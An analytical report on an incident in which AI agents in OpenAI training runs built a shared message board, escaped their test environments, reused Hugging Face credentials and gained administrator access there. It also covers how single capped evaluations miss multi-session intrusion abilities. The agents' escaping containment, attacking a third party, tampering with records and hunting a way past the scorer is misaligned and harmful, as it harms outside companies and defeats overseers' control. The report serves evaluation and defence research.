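### From a request for help to an intrusion

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving notes for one another since May, during training. OpenAI found that some first wrote notes into shared systems as external memory. Other agents came across the notes and inferred that they were not alone. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the service that held the notes, which erased them all, along with the earlier findings they contained. It restarted the tests the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were leaving notes again. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced the habit.

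Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible started what became the main message board and asked for ideas in the first message. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files. During those days, agents left their isolated test environments, reached the internet and tampered with parts of some of their records.

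| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 9 July, morning | The same agent hands its findings to one with a larger budget |
| 10 July, about 9:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details and posts them |
| 11 July, about 4:40 | The agent that found the login details gets files from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
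| 12 July, about 1:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest |

The agents worked for about 54 hours before they got anything out of Hugging Face's servers. Once they could run commands there, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several of its clusters, according to OpenAI.

### How the work outlasted the runs

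The agents' test environments sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped what it had learned since, but its messages on the board remained. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Some agents began saving copies of their notes on the board to protect them from resets.

The board also kept a record of failures, which are easy to lose when a run ends. One agent volunteered for a risky experiment on its own environment, announced it beforehand, and never reported back. Within ten minutes the others had concluded that the damage was permanent and posted a warning not to repeat the test.

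The second mechanism was a handover between runs with different budgets. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. After reading that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, the newcomer decided not to check it again.

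The founder's run had not quite ended, and it was still repeating other agents' experiments later that day. Because the two runs overlapped, the newcomer could ask questions, unlike an agent that has only notes from an earlier run. The newcomer went on to organize much of the group's work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

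Agents close to the end of their budgets contributed in a third way, by gathering information for others. An agent could answer some questions about the test only by risking failure on its own task or by submitting its answer, which ended its run. Agents with little budget left had less to lose by trying this than agents with days left. The organizer therefore assigned some long-running agents to find and recruit agents that were nearly finished. Several attempts on 10 July produced nothing. Early on 11 July, one recruit arranged for a message to reach the board after its run ended, and the message contained part of a command that the scoring program used.

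The agent that first proposed these experiments cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Another agent ended its run early after the others persuaded it to, although it still had a very large budget.

Shared notes also spread mistakes. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, the agents took four hours to find a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not rely on it because they expected a second check, described by Wang and colleagues, in which an AI model reads the record of a run to see whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Most of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, resulted from this wrong assumption, which agents kept repeating on the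 board. It occupied hundreds of agents for days, whereas the false success in SecFlow's files wasted 27 tests.

### One run's budget and the group's budget

Ten separate runs do not add up to one long run if each starts with nothing. With shared notes, they can. Suppose a task takes W tokens of work, each run has a cap of b tokens, and each spends r tokens reading what earlier runs left. If later runs can use everything that earlier ones recorded, the number of runs the task needs is

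n = W / (b − r), rounded up.

If a task takes 40 million tokens and each run is capped at 10 million, 1 million of which go to reading notes, the group needs five runs to finish. If half of the recorded work is wrong or unusable, it needs nine. If reading the notes takes all 10 million tokens, no run can add anything.

Less than a day after the board started, an agent at OpenAI complained that the list of top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes. At roughly four characters per token, that is 3.5 million tokens, more than three times the context window of a current Claude model. Other agents then set up separate mailboxes so that they could read only what concerned them.

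OpenAI has not published the token budgets of the runs, so the group's total budget is unknown. A single agent's records often ran to many millions of tokens. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board used 5 million, the total would be 6 billion, 60 times what UK AISI allows for a run on its cyber ranges. The true figure could be quite different, but a cap on each run would not have limited it, because the only limit was the number of runs that could reach the notes.

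An evaluator can attribute a score to one run's budget only if nothing useful survives from other runs. An agent that started on 11 July could join an attack that others had spent more than two days preparing, and most newcomers did so very quickly. If an evaluator looks only at that agent's own run, the agent seems to have broken into a company in a few hours. The work also does not necessarily stop when a run hits its limit, because another run may continue it.

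The same arithmetic applies to intruders who keep files on purpose, as GTG-1002 did. In OpenAI's test, the agents created the store themselves, although the designers had intended each run to start without data from earlier ones.

### What each account counted

Three organizations have published figures on the incident, and each counted what it could see. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew where the attack came from, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) raises this to about 17,600 actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the explanation that the record of these actions came from logs on an outside machine the agents used as a base.

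| Account | What it counts | Figures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Actions recovered from one outside machine | About 17,600 | 9 to 13 July |
| OpenAI | Systems and data compromised | 41 production workers (machines that process datasets), 4 private code repositories | 11 to 13 July |
| Wijk and colleagues | Agents | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | 7 to 13 July |
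| Wijk and colleagues | Messages and files | Over 70,000 | 8 to 13 July |

The period Hugging Face gives is longer than the intrusion into its own systems, because the log begins at 2:28 on 9 July, when the agents were using the outside machine but had not yet got into Hugging Face. The log includes only actions that went through that machine, and an agent could contribute to the attack without using it, so dividing 17,600 actions by 700 agents does not show that each took about 25.

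Even the number of messages depends on how they are counted. The agents split large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the board held about 1.2 million entries. Wijk and colleagues put the pieces back together before counting.

The accounts agree that the agents were busiest on 11 July. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) places 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, on that day, and message traffic on the board peaked then too. Because the two records come from different machines and different investigators, the timing is one of the better-supported facts about the incident.

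The attackers looked like a single intruder to Hugging Face. Its first disclosure describes one agent framework working through many short-lived environments, and its later timeline refers to "the agent" throughout. OpenAI could see that this one campaign was made up of several hundred separate runs. A victim measuring how long an attack lasted has to count the whole campaign, while a test normally reports on each run.

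### Could one long run have done the same?

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a lone agent of similar ability likely would not have reached, even with a very long run. This is hard to dispute for some experiments, because a lone agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't learn what happens afterward.

But most of the milestones they list concern the test, such as learning how the scorer worked or building shared tools. A single agent might have managed the break-in at Hugging Face. One agent found the login details on 10 July and 19 hours later found how to get files from the server. Most agents stopped 21 hours after those first files. The total of 40 hours is slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range. Some of OpenAI's runs had budgets for many days, so a lone agent could have had enough time.

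It might not have had the ideas, though. The agent that found the login details was following up a request on the board, and a different agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's systems.

The number of agents may explain part of the result without any memory. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 500 chance of making some discovery, the chance that at least one would make it is about 91% (1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰). Shared notes then let other agents use the discovery, which in separate runs would have helped only the agent that made it. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face within hours of the first success. As in the ransomware attack that took less than ten hours, this depended more on the record being shared than on how long it lasted.

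The model is another reason for caution, because most of the work was done by an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. A model without that training might have ignored the notes or given up earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part, with its cyber safeguards switched off. It produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the investigators' largest set, about 10%, and roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. Sol's agents were able to use a shared record, but the research model had started it.

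On 19 July, in a separate run, agents using a third model, also unreleased, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need a lasting foothold there because they could create new credentials at any time. Persistent memory took the place of persistent access in this case, and it worked across six days and two different models, with no sign that anyone had planned a handover.

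The best way to separate these explanations would be to run the same agents with and without the board, but none of the published accounts includes such a comparison. The investigators' data covers only agents that used the board. The tens of thousands of agents that didn't use it would make a poor control group anyway, because agents with larger budgets were more likely to find the notes.

The events of 12 July are the closest thing to an experiment on whether the attack could outlast the agents leading it. At about 1:30 a large share of the agents stopped, apparently because something outside the runs ended them. All eleven agents that a later analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The surviving agents still had the notes and stolen credentials. They downloaded a large private file that evening and got into source code on 13 July. The attack could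 therefore continue without its main coordinators, but with fewer agents it shrank from 3,892 recorded actions on 12 July to 1,130 on 13 July. Some agents may also have given up, since nothing they took from Hugging Face had helped them with the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues are cautious about how much the collaboration achieved. They ran no experiments on how hard the milestones were, and they say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By 13 July the agents had still not found the general way past the scorer that they wanted. Some of their coordination was also poor. One agent announced a plan that others could veto, but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another predicted the next wave of resets from the gap between two earlier ones and persuaded others to hurry, but no wave came at that time.

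### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators saw far more than outsiders usually do, but OpenAI limited what they could examine and publish. It chose the dates they could examine, agreed with them on seven questions and could remove any non-public information from their text. They worked on its premises for six days in total. They couldn't query the main model or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, and their remit didn't include checking OpenAI's own report.

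OpenAI also removed the sizes of the runs' budgets and the number and frequency of resets, to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, which were mainly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. But the missing figures are the most important ones for comparing a run's budget with a group's. Without them, outsiders can't calculate how many capped runs the intrusion was equivalent to, or how often an agent had to recover its work from notes.

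Their access did improve, and what they learned as a result shows how partial records can mislead. The roughly 285 transcripts from their second visit contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300, from their third visit, contained a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Until then, they had thought the name shared by the two agents in the handover referred to a phase of a project. They understood which agent had passed work to which only when they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

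The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the material. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigators found Sol unreliable and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. That could affect their view that a lone agent would have achieved less. It is less of a problem for their account of the handover, which quotes the messages directly.

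METR and Redwood took no payment for the work, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Hugging Face's logs provide a partial check because OpenAI did not control them. The logs support the dates and scale of the attack, but they can't show what an agent read on the board before it acted.

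## Which abilities does a single capped run leave unobserved?

Some abilities go unobserved only because the run ends too early, and a larger budget reveals them. Others depend on something that no single run includes, whatever its budget, such as notes from an earlier session, a second target or a password that changes overnight.

### What a larger budget reveals

A single capped run most obviously misses an agent's ability to solve a task late, which UK AISI and Irregular observed when they raised their limits. It also misses the ability to recover after many failures, because an agent can't show that its tenth idea works if the run stops during its third. There is good evidence that both abilities matter in intrusions. In Operation Snowball, for instance, the agent kept changing its approach when security software blocked its tools.

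A larger budget can also reveal weaknesses. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up. A test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens could miss many of them and make the agent look steadier than it is.

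### What no budget reveals

| Ability | What a single run lacks | Evidence that it matters in intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes that a fresh session can use | A later session to read them | Strong that intruders rely on notes, weak on how much they gain |
| Resuming from notes | An earlier session | Fairly strong, including one handover in the agents' own words |
| Noticing that a recorded fact is out of date | Changes while the agent is idle | Weak, with no documented case |
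| Waiting for events | Events that take hours or days | Strong that campaigns wait, weak that the model has to be good at it |
| Using what one target taught against another | A second target | Weak, since nobody has measured the effect |
| Keeping several targets apart | A second target | Weak, with no documented mix-up |
| Correcting false entries before they spread | Later sessions or other agents to inherit the error | Strong, with two documented cases |

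A long run with compaction partly reveals some of these abilities, because the agent has to work from its own summaries and may have to correct an error in one.

### Writing notes and resuming from them

In an ordinary test, nobody reads the agent's notes after the run, so the agent gains little by writing good ones. There is also no later run to show whether the notes would have helped.

Research on programming offers the best measurements of how much a record of earlier work helps. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had a fresh agent take over each time. The fresh agent received either the unfinished files alone or the files plus a log of, or notes on, the earlier work. With a log or notes, it typically needed 20 to 59% fewer steps and 42 to 63% fewer tokens than with the files alone.

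The success rate improved less. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, while notes made a statistically clear difference for only one of the three models. A test that counts only successes would therefore miss most of the benefit. Saving steps may matter more to an intruder than to a programmer, because every step in someone else's network could expose the intrusion.

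Notes and logs helped a good deal when the first agent had just seen a check fail and begun a repair. The files showed what it had changed, but not what it had tested or why. An intruder's agent probably depends on notes even more, because a failed login leaves no half-finished file for the next session to inspect.

These results come from fairly small open models, and KC and Budathoki froze the files during the handover, so no note could go out of date. After finding the right note, an agent must also continue the work. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) scores these two abilities separately, since an agent might do only one of them well.

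Intruders rely on notes. GTG-1002, GTG-10007 and SecFlow all kept them, and in July 2026 an agent at OpenAI took over another agent's research from a file. But none of these cases shows how much worse the intruders would have done with poor notes.

Some handovers need almost no notes. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that criminals who break into a network now pass it to a second group after a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group receives persistent access and can explore the network for itself.

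### Noticing that a note is out of date

In most test networks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so old notes are as reliable as new ones. This design is also common in tests of computer use. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) lists nine well-known examples in which the agent looks, acts and looks again, with no provision for the environment to change while the agent thinks.

Real networks keep changing. Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days. If a company replaces every password every 90 days, any password a spy noted on the first day will have stopped working by day 122.

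Models have been poor at noticing such changes when nobody points them out. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark overturns an earlier fact without saying so. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg months later and then asks for help planning the commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 16% correctly.

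Gemini was right 92% of the time in the simpler scenarios when asked directly whether a fact still held. It was right only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. A plan that an agent wrote on Monday similarly depends on Monday's facts still being true. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026, so current models may do considerably better.

More storage doesn't solve the problem. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of personal assistants, attributes failures more to memories that don't stay current than to limited capacity. An old fact can even do harm when the new one is right beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), two small models got every question right when given four facts, one of which answered the question. When an outdated version of the answer replaced one of the irrelevant facts,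 accuracy fell to 45% for one model and 88% for the other. Part of the drop may have another cause, because the "outdated" answers were often true in the real world and the "current" ones were invented.

Software can do some of the work of keeping notes current. Murshed (2026) found in *StaleBench* that an ordinary similarity search returned an outdated version first for 53% of queries. Overwriting the old entry with each new one put the current version first 97% of the time, as long as every entry used the full name. When later entries used short forms, that figure fell to 17%, because the software could no longer match entries about the same thing. A matcher that tolerated abbreviations raised it to 71%. An intruder's notes are likely to have this problem, since one machine may appear as a number, a host name and "the old file server".

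Dates help a model judge old notes only if the dates are correct. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested four small models that had both an old note and a reliable current source. The largest model usually ignored the note when it looked old. When the note's date was even one day later than the current source's, the model followed it far more often, and in the hardest version of the test it did so every time. An agent could cause this error itself by copying Monday's password into a summary dated Wednesday. When software resolved the conflict before the model saw it, all four models were almost always right.

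That remedy works only if the correct fact is somewhere in the record. If an administrator changes a password, the intruder's notes still contain only the old one. The agent has to suspect that the old password is wrong, which is a different task from choosing between two recorded versions.

An agent can quickly check whether a recorded password still works by trying it, though the attempt may trigger an alert. A note that nobody is monitoring a server is more dangerous, because the agent may learn that it is wrong only when a defender responds. No published account has so far traced the failure of an AI-run intrusion to an outdated note.

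### Correcting false entries before they spread

Unlike an outdated note, a false entry is wrong from the start, and a later session may have nothing to check it against.

In *MemDoctor* (2026), planting false values in an agent's memory raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 80% of the false values were still there at the end of the dialogue. The increase was 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer, and 68 points when nothing else did. A short run with its full history is closer to the first condition, while a new session with a page of notes is closer to the second.

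Removing an error gets harder once an agent has acted on it. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), repairing the stored memory did more to stop an error from spreading than correcting the conversation alone, and doing both nearly eliminated the effect. Errors can also persist in copies. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how an agent that looks up an answer and saves it again can build up duplicates, which remain after someone corrects the original.

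An error can also return after every copy of it is gone. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that draw general rules from their past work. A bad rule leads to bad actions, the log records those actions, and the agent may later draw the same rule from the log. They found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

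Agents also record plans as if somebody had agreed to them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports that, in the memories of two personal agents, 86 to 100% of the saved proposals that the user had never accepted appeared as confirmed information. One of the agents, Hermes, is apparently the framework that the operator in Zhuhai used. In a campaign like GTG-1002's, where people approved each break-in, such an error could lead an agent to treat a request that nobody had approved as permission days later.

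Actual attacks provide stronger evidence for this ability than for any other in the table. Investigators could trace both SecFlow's false success and the OpenAI agents' mistaken belief about a second check from one task to the next. An ordinary run would have ended before either error was passed on.

### Waiting for something to happen

In most tests, waiting looks like failure because nothing new will happen in the network before time runs out, and an agent that does nothing will end its run without the flag.

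A few newer tests include events that happen on their own. In *Gaia2* (2026), the environment changes independently of the agent, though a run still stops after 200 steps. *Learning to Wait* (2025) required agents to judge how long a background process would take, to avoid checking on it too often or too late.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks that involve waiting, such as watching a page of job advertisements and applying when a suitable one appears. In 20 of them the event never happens, and the agent passes by continuing to wait. Agents completed 46 to 75% of the tasks, depending on the model and the harness.

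When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, the harness made a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed 56% of them for $4.65 when it could only sleep for a fixed time and look again, and 69% for $0.48 when a tool woke it after a relevant change to the page. This suggests that software can do most of the waiting, while the model decides what to wait for and how to respond.

Forty minutes is much shorter than a weekend. Intrusions do involve waiting, as when GTG-1002's operators went home every evening. But their framework could restart Claude in the morning, so the case doesn't show that Claude needed any skill at waiting.

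### Learning from other targets without mixing them up

Starting each run clean keeps a test fair, but it also prevents an agent from using what it learned on other tasks. Intruders have no such restriction, and many have plenty of targets to learn from. GTG-1002 had about 30, and BOSSAI had hundreds. If an agent learns from the first ten companies that a certain product is usually badly configured, the eleventh may be easier to break into.

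Wang, Panaganti and Zhou measured this kind of learning on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They tested three models on each set of tasks, comparing an ordinary agent with one that could look up records of its earlier tasks. The agent with records did better in all nine comparisons, by 5 to 23 percentage points.

General rules drawn from the records were less useful than the records themselves in seven of the nine cases. One method that stored such rules cut a model's success on household chores from 29% to 7%. The best overall results came from keeping the raw records, writing new advice for each task, and discarding that advice afterward. Intruders who save polished procedures, as the Hermes Agent operator did, may therefore gain less than they expect. Nobody has checked whether an intruder's later targets were easier than the earlier ones.

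An agent that shares one memory across targets risks using facts about one target in work on another. *Eywa* (2026), which proposes a memory system for agents, calls the use of a memory from the wrong person or organization a "scope gap". An intruder's agent with this problem might try one company's password at another. The attempt would fail, and it could help investigators connect the two cases.

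Software can prevent some mix-ups by keeping a separate context for each target, as GTG-1002 did. But *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a security study of AI systems built for hacking, finds that few of these systems require or even suggest rebuilding their working environment between targets. It also warns that outsiders could plant false information in such a system's memory, where it would outlast the operation. No published account of a real campaign reports a mix-up.

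An agent with many targets has to reuse methods across them without carrying over facts specific to one target. Keeping each target's memory strictly separate protects against confusion, but it also prevents the agent from learning from earlier targets. A test with one target can't show how well the agent or its harness's developers handle this tradeoff.

### Is a campaign just a chain of short runs?

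There is a serious argument that none of this requires new tests. The longest stretch of GTG-1002's work that Anthropic documented between human decisions was about six hours, and capped runs already last longer. A campaign is a series of such stretches, and ordinary software can carry the state from one to the next. If evaluators know how often an agent completes each stretch, they can multiply those rates to predict how often it would complete the whole campaign.

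Much of the evidence above supports this. Software settled conflicts between old and new facts better than small models did, and a better tool let agents wait using few resources. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) describes a hacking agent whose harness stores each attack path as a branch of a tree and gives the model only the relevant branch. The model gets a short task with good instructions, so it doesn't need to remember the whole campaign.

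Starting afresh can even be an advantage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that a model with its own earlier mistakes in its context tends to make more of them. A new session with clean notes removes those mistakes from the context. Some runs on Vending-Bench went off course, and a harness could rescue such a run by stopping it and restarting from the last good record.

The prediction depends mostly on what happens after a failure. Suppose a campaign has ten links and an agent completes each one 90% of the time. If any failure ends the campaign, and failures are independent, all ten succeed 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or 35%. If the harness can retry each link r times, the chance is

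(1 − 0.1^(r + 1))¹⁰

With one retry, this is already 90%.

| What happens when a link fails | Chance that one link succeeds in the end | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign ends | 90% | 35% |
| The agent gets one more try | 99% | 90% |
| The agent gets two more tries | 99.9% | 99% |
| Unlimited tries, but half of the links that fail at first do so because of a false note that every try relies on | 95% | 60% |
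| Unlimited tries, but half of all failed tries alert a defender who ends the campaign | 94.7% | 58% |

In the fourth row, 5% of links can never succeed, however often the agent tries. In the last row, a link's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), because each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign and otherwise allows another try.

So the same 90% success rate in a short test is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 35% to 99% for the campaign. A short test measures the 90% well, but not whether the next attempt starts from a correct record or whether a defender will allow another attempt.

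The chain argument holds best when an agent with a good harness carries out a quick theft. Its notes are only hours old, a failed attempt costs a few dollars, and it can try again. The argument also holds for a campaign in which people check the record between stretches, as long as they check it well. In these cases, evaluators could make a reasonable forecast by testing each stretch with a harness like the intruder's.

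It fails when the links affect one another. The agent starts link six from whatever state link five left, including any errors, while a test of link six normally starts from a state the evaluators prepared. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a system treats earlier results as fact in later stages of a task, so it grows more confident even as its errors accumulate. The 90% for link six was measured without inherited errors, so it may be too high.

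The "ordinary software" in this argument also differs from one intruder to another. GTG-1002's framework was the hardest part of its system to build. If an intruder's framework is poor, the model has to keep its own records, and the risk depends partly on how well it does that.

### How long can an intruder go unnoticed?

Capped tests can overstate what an agent would achieve in a real network. In a range without defenders, a slow agent does as well as a fast one, but in a real company each additional day gives someone another chance to notice the intrusion.

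In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders were in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden longer, often on devices at the edge of a network that lack the usual monitoring. Those who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. Organizations are also getting better at finding intruders themselves, and were the first to notice in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

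As a rough guide, suppose the chance of detection is the same every day and half of all intrusions are detected within 14 days. The probability that an intruder stays undetected for t days is then 0.5^(t / 14), which is 97% for a 15-hour run, 78% for five days and 50% for two weeks. For spies, whose median time to detection is 122 days, the two-week probability is 92%.

A campaign's duration can therefore affect its success as much as the agent's skill does. The ten-link campaign with one retry per link succeeds 90% of the time in an empty network. The risk of detection lowers this to about 88% if the campaign takes 15 hours, and to about 55% if it takes ten days because a person approves one link a day, even though the agent does the same work equally well.

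Mandiant's figures are an imperfect guide to AI agents. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, so the intruders were mostly people using ordinary methods. An agent that makes several requests per second may be easier to notice than a person. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, and extortionists end the count early by sending a demand. The true median for careful spies could be much longer.

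Delay sometimes also helps the intruder. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for nearly 400 days, the evidence of how they got in is usually gone, and defenders may secure the wrong entry point.

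## How could work resumed over several days be tested?

An evaluator could stop an agent partway through an attack, change something in the network, and start a new session that has only the notes from the first session. Existing experiments each cover part of this test. Some switch off a hacking agent's memory, others interrupt agents doing other kinds of work, and a few put agents on live or defended networks.

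### Hacking agents with and without memory

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) tests an agent called PentestGPT v2 with some of its components switched off. Memory helped a little on every benchmark. On GOAD, a practice network of Windows machines, the agent broke into four machines with its memory and three without it, because the fourth break-in required credentials from earlier in the attack. Better tools raised its score on XBOW, a set of separate hacking tasks, from 54 to 68, but did not get it into any more machines on GOAD.

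The effect was larger in *APT-Agent* (2026), where the agent lost 13 of its 59 successes without a component called the CMM, which apparently keeps track of the attack so far. Efficiency fell even more, and against one chat server the data-theft stage took an average of 52 steps without the component and 3 with it.

| Agent | Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT v2 | XBOW tasks | Score of 77 | Score of 85 |
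| PentestGPT v2 | 13 separate machines | 11 | 12 |
| PentestGPT v2 | GOAD network | 3 machines | 4 machines |
| APT-Agent | 70 attacks | 46 successes | 59 successes |

Other agents use memory to learn from earlier tasks. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a system that attacks other AI agents rather than networks. Lessons from earlier runs raised its success rate by about 7 percentage points on each of two benchmarks, averaged over four models. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) reports that its system scored substantially lower without long-term memory, particularly on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities.

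However, putting more memory in the prompt can make an agent perform worse. The hacking agent in *Shell or Nothing* did considerably worse when it received its entire record instead of just the relevant branch.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of hacking agents, distinguishes short-term from long-term memory. In those terms, PentestGPT v2 and APT-Agent seem to have gained from short-term memory within one attack, while ASPIRE and Co-RedTeam used long-term memory to carry lessons from finished tasks to new ones. None of these comparisons involved resuming an unfinished attack in a new session, as an intruder does after a weekend.

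### Splitting one job between sessions

*The Agent Board* (2026) includes a small experiment on this kind of handover, though with database work. An agent moves tables one at a time and discovers partway through that it must keep using a certain setting. It then starts a job that takes hours, and it has to end its turn. When it resumes, it must give the job number, how many tables it has moved, which table is next and the setting.

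| What the resuming agent received | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A note with contents chosen by the agent | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| A note written from a checklist of facts | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A vague note, or nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With 200 tables, a checklist raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. An evaluator who gives an agent a notes file but no advice on what to record could therefore badly underestimate what the same model would do in a well-designed harness. This was an easy case for a checklist, because the next session needed only four short facts. A program that manages an intrusion can prompt the agent to record passwords and times, but its developer can't list everything that might matter later.

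The notes also shortened the prompt for the resumed session from 8,308 tokens to 639. Over a single resumption, writing the notes used more tokens than the shorter prompt saved, for a total of 10,978 tokens with notes against 9,401 without. But a model re-reads its prompt at every call, so the notes would probably reduce the total by the second call.

When a model resumes from its own notes, its score depends on both how well it wrote them and how well it used them. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* removes the effect of note-writing by giving every model the same earlier history, cut off at the same point. An evaluator could do the same with an intrusion, and could also compare how well models write notes by giving each model's notes to a single fixed model.

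### A university network with 8,000 machines

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They also paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in the same network. The professionals had access for four days and could do up to ten hours of active work. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, ran for 16 hours, of which only the first ten counted. It worked in sessions, summarizing its progress, clearing its context and then resuming.

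One version of ARTEMIS, which used several companies' models, found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall. Another version, which used only GPT-5, did better than five of the ten professionals. GPT-5 did better than only two of them in Codex, which stopped on its own after less than 20 minutes. It did worse than all ten in another harness, CyAgent, which stopped after just under two hours.

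On Cybench's short tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 48.6% of the time in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. So a harness that adds almost nothing on short tasks can make a large difference in a long operation. ARTEMIS not only resumed work but also ran up to eight agents in parallel, wrote instructions for each and checked their findings. Lin and colleagues did not test these features separately, so it is unknown how much of that large difference came from resuming work.

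ARTEMIS also made a mistake that could mislead a later session. It reported a successful login with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", when the server had only sent it back to the login page. People also lose track of findings, as when one of the best-placed professionals noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it.

The experiment was shorter and safer than a real intrusion. Professional tests usually last one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The agents used models from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the difference between harnesses is still relevant.

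*AgentCyberRange* (2026) comes closer to real defences by testing agents on simulated networks whose machines try to block attacks. The agents got past some of these defences by altering their attacks, but they left warning signs and struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in. Their results also varied widely between runs, so an evaluator would need many runs to measure a subtle effect such as that of better notes.

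### Four ways to spend 50 million tokens

The following design is illustrative, and its results are invented. An evaluator uses one of four ways to give an agent 50 million tokens for breaking into a simulated network.

| Condition | Sessions | What carries over | Network | Invented success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long run | One of 50 million tokens | The history, with compaction | Unchanged | 50% |
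| Notes | Five of 10 million | The agent's notes | Unchanged | 60% |
| No notes | Five of 10 million | Nothing | Unchanged | 41% |
| Changed network | Five of 10 million | The agent's notes | Changed between sessions | 45% |

An attempt counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any point before its tokens run out. Before each new session, the evaluator undoes whatever the agent did to the network and tells the agent that this has been done. Without this reset, an agent without notes might find an account it had created earlier, and that persistent access would partly replace the missing memory.

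The condition without notes is the necessary baseline because five sessions are also five chances. If one session succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent sessions succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 41%

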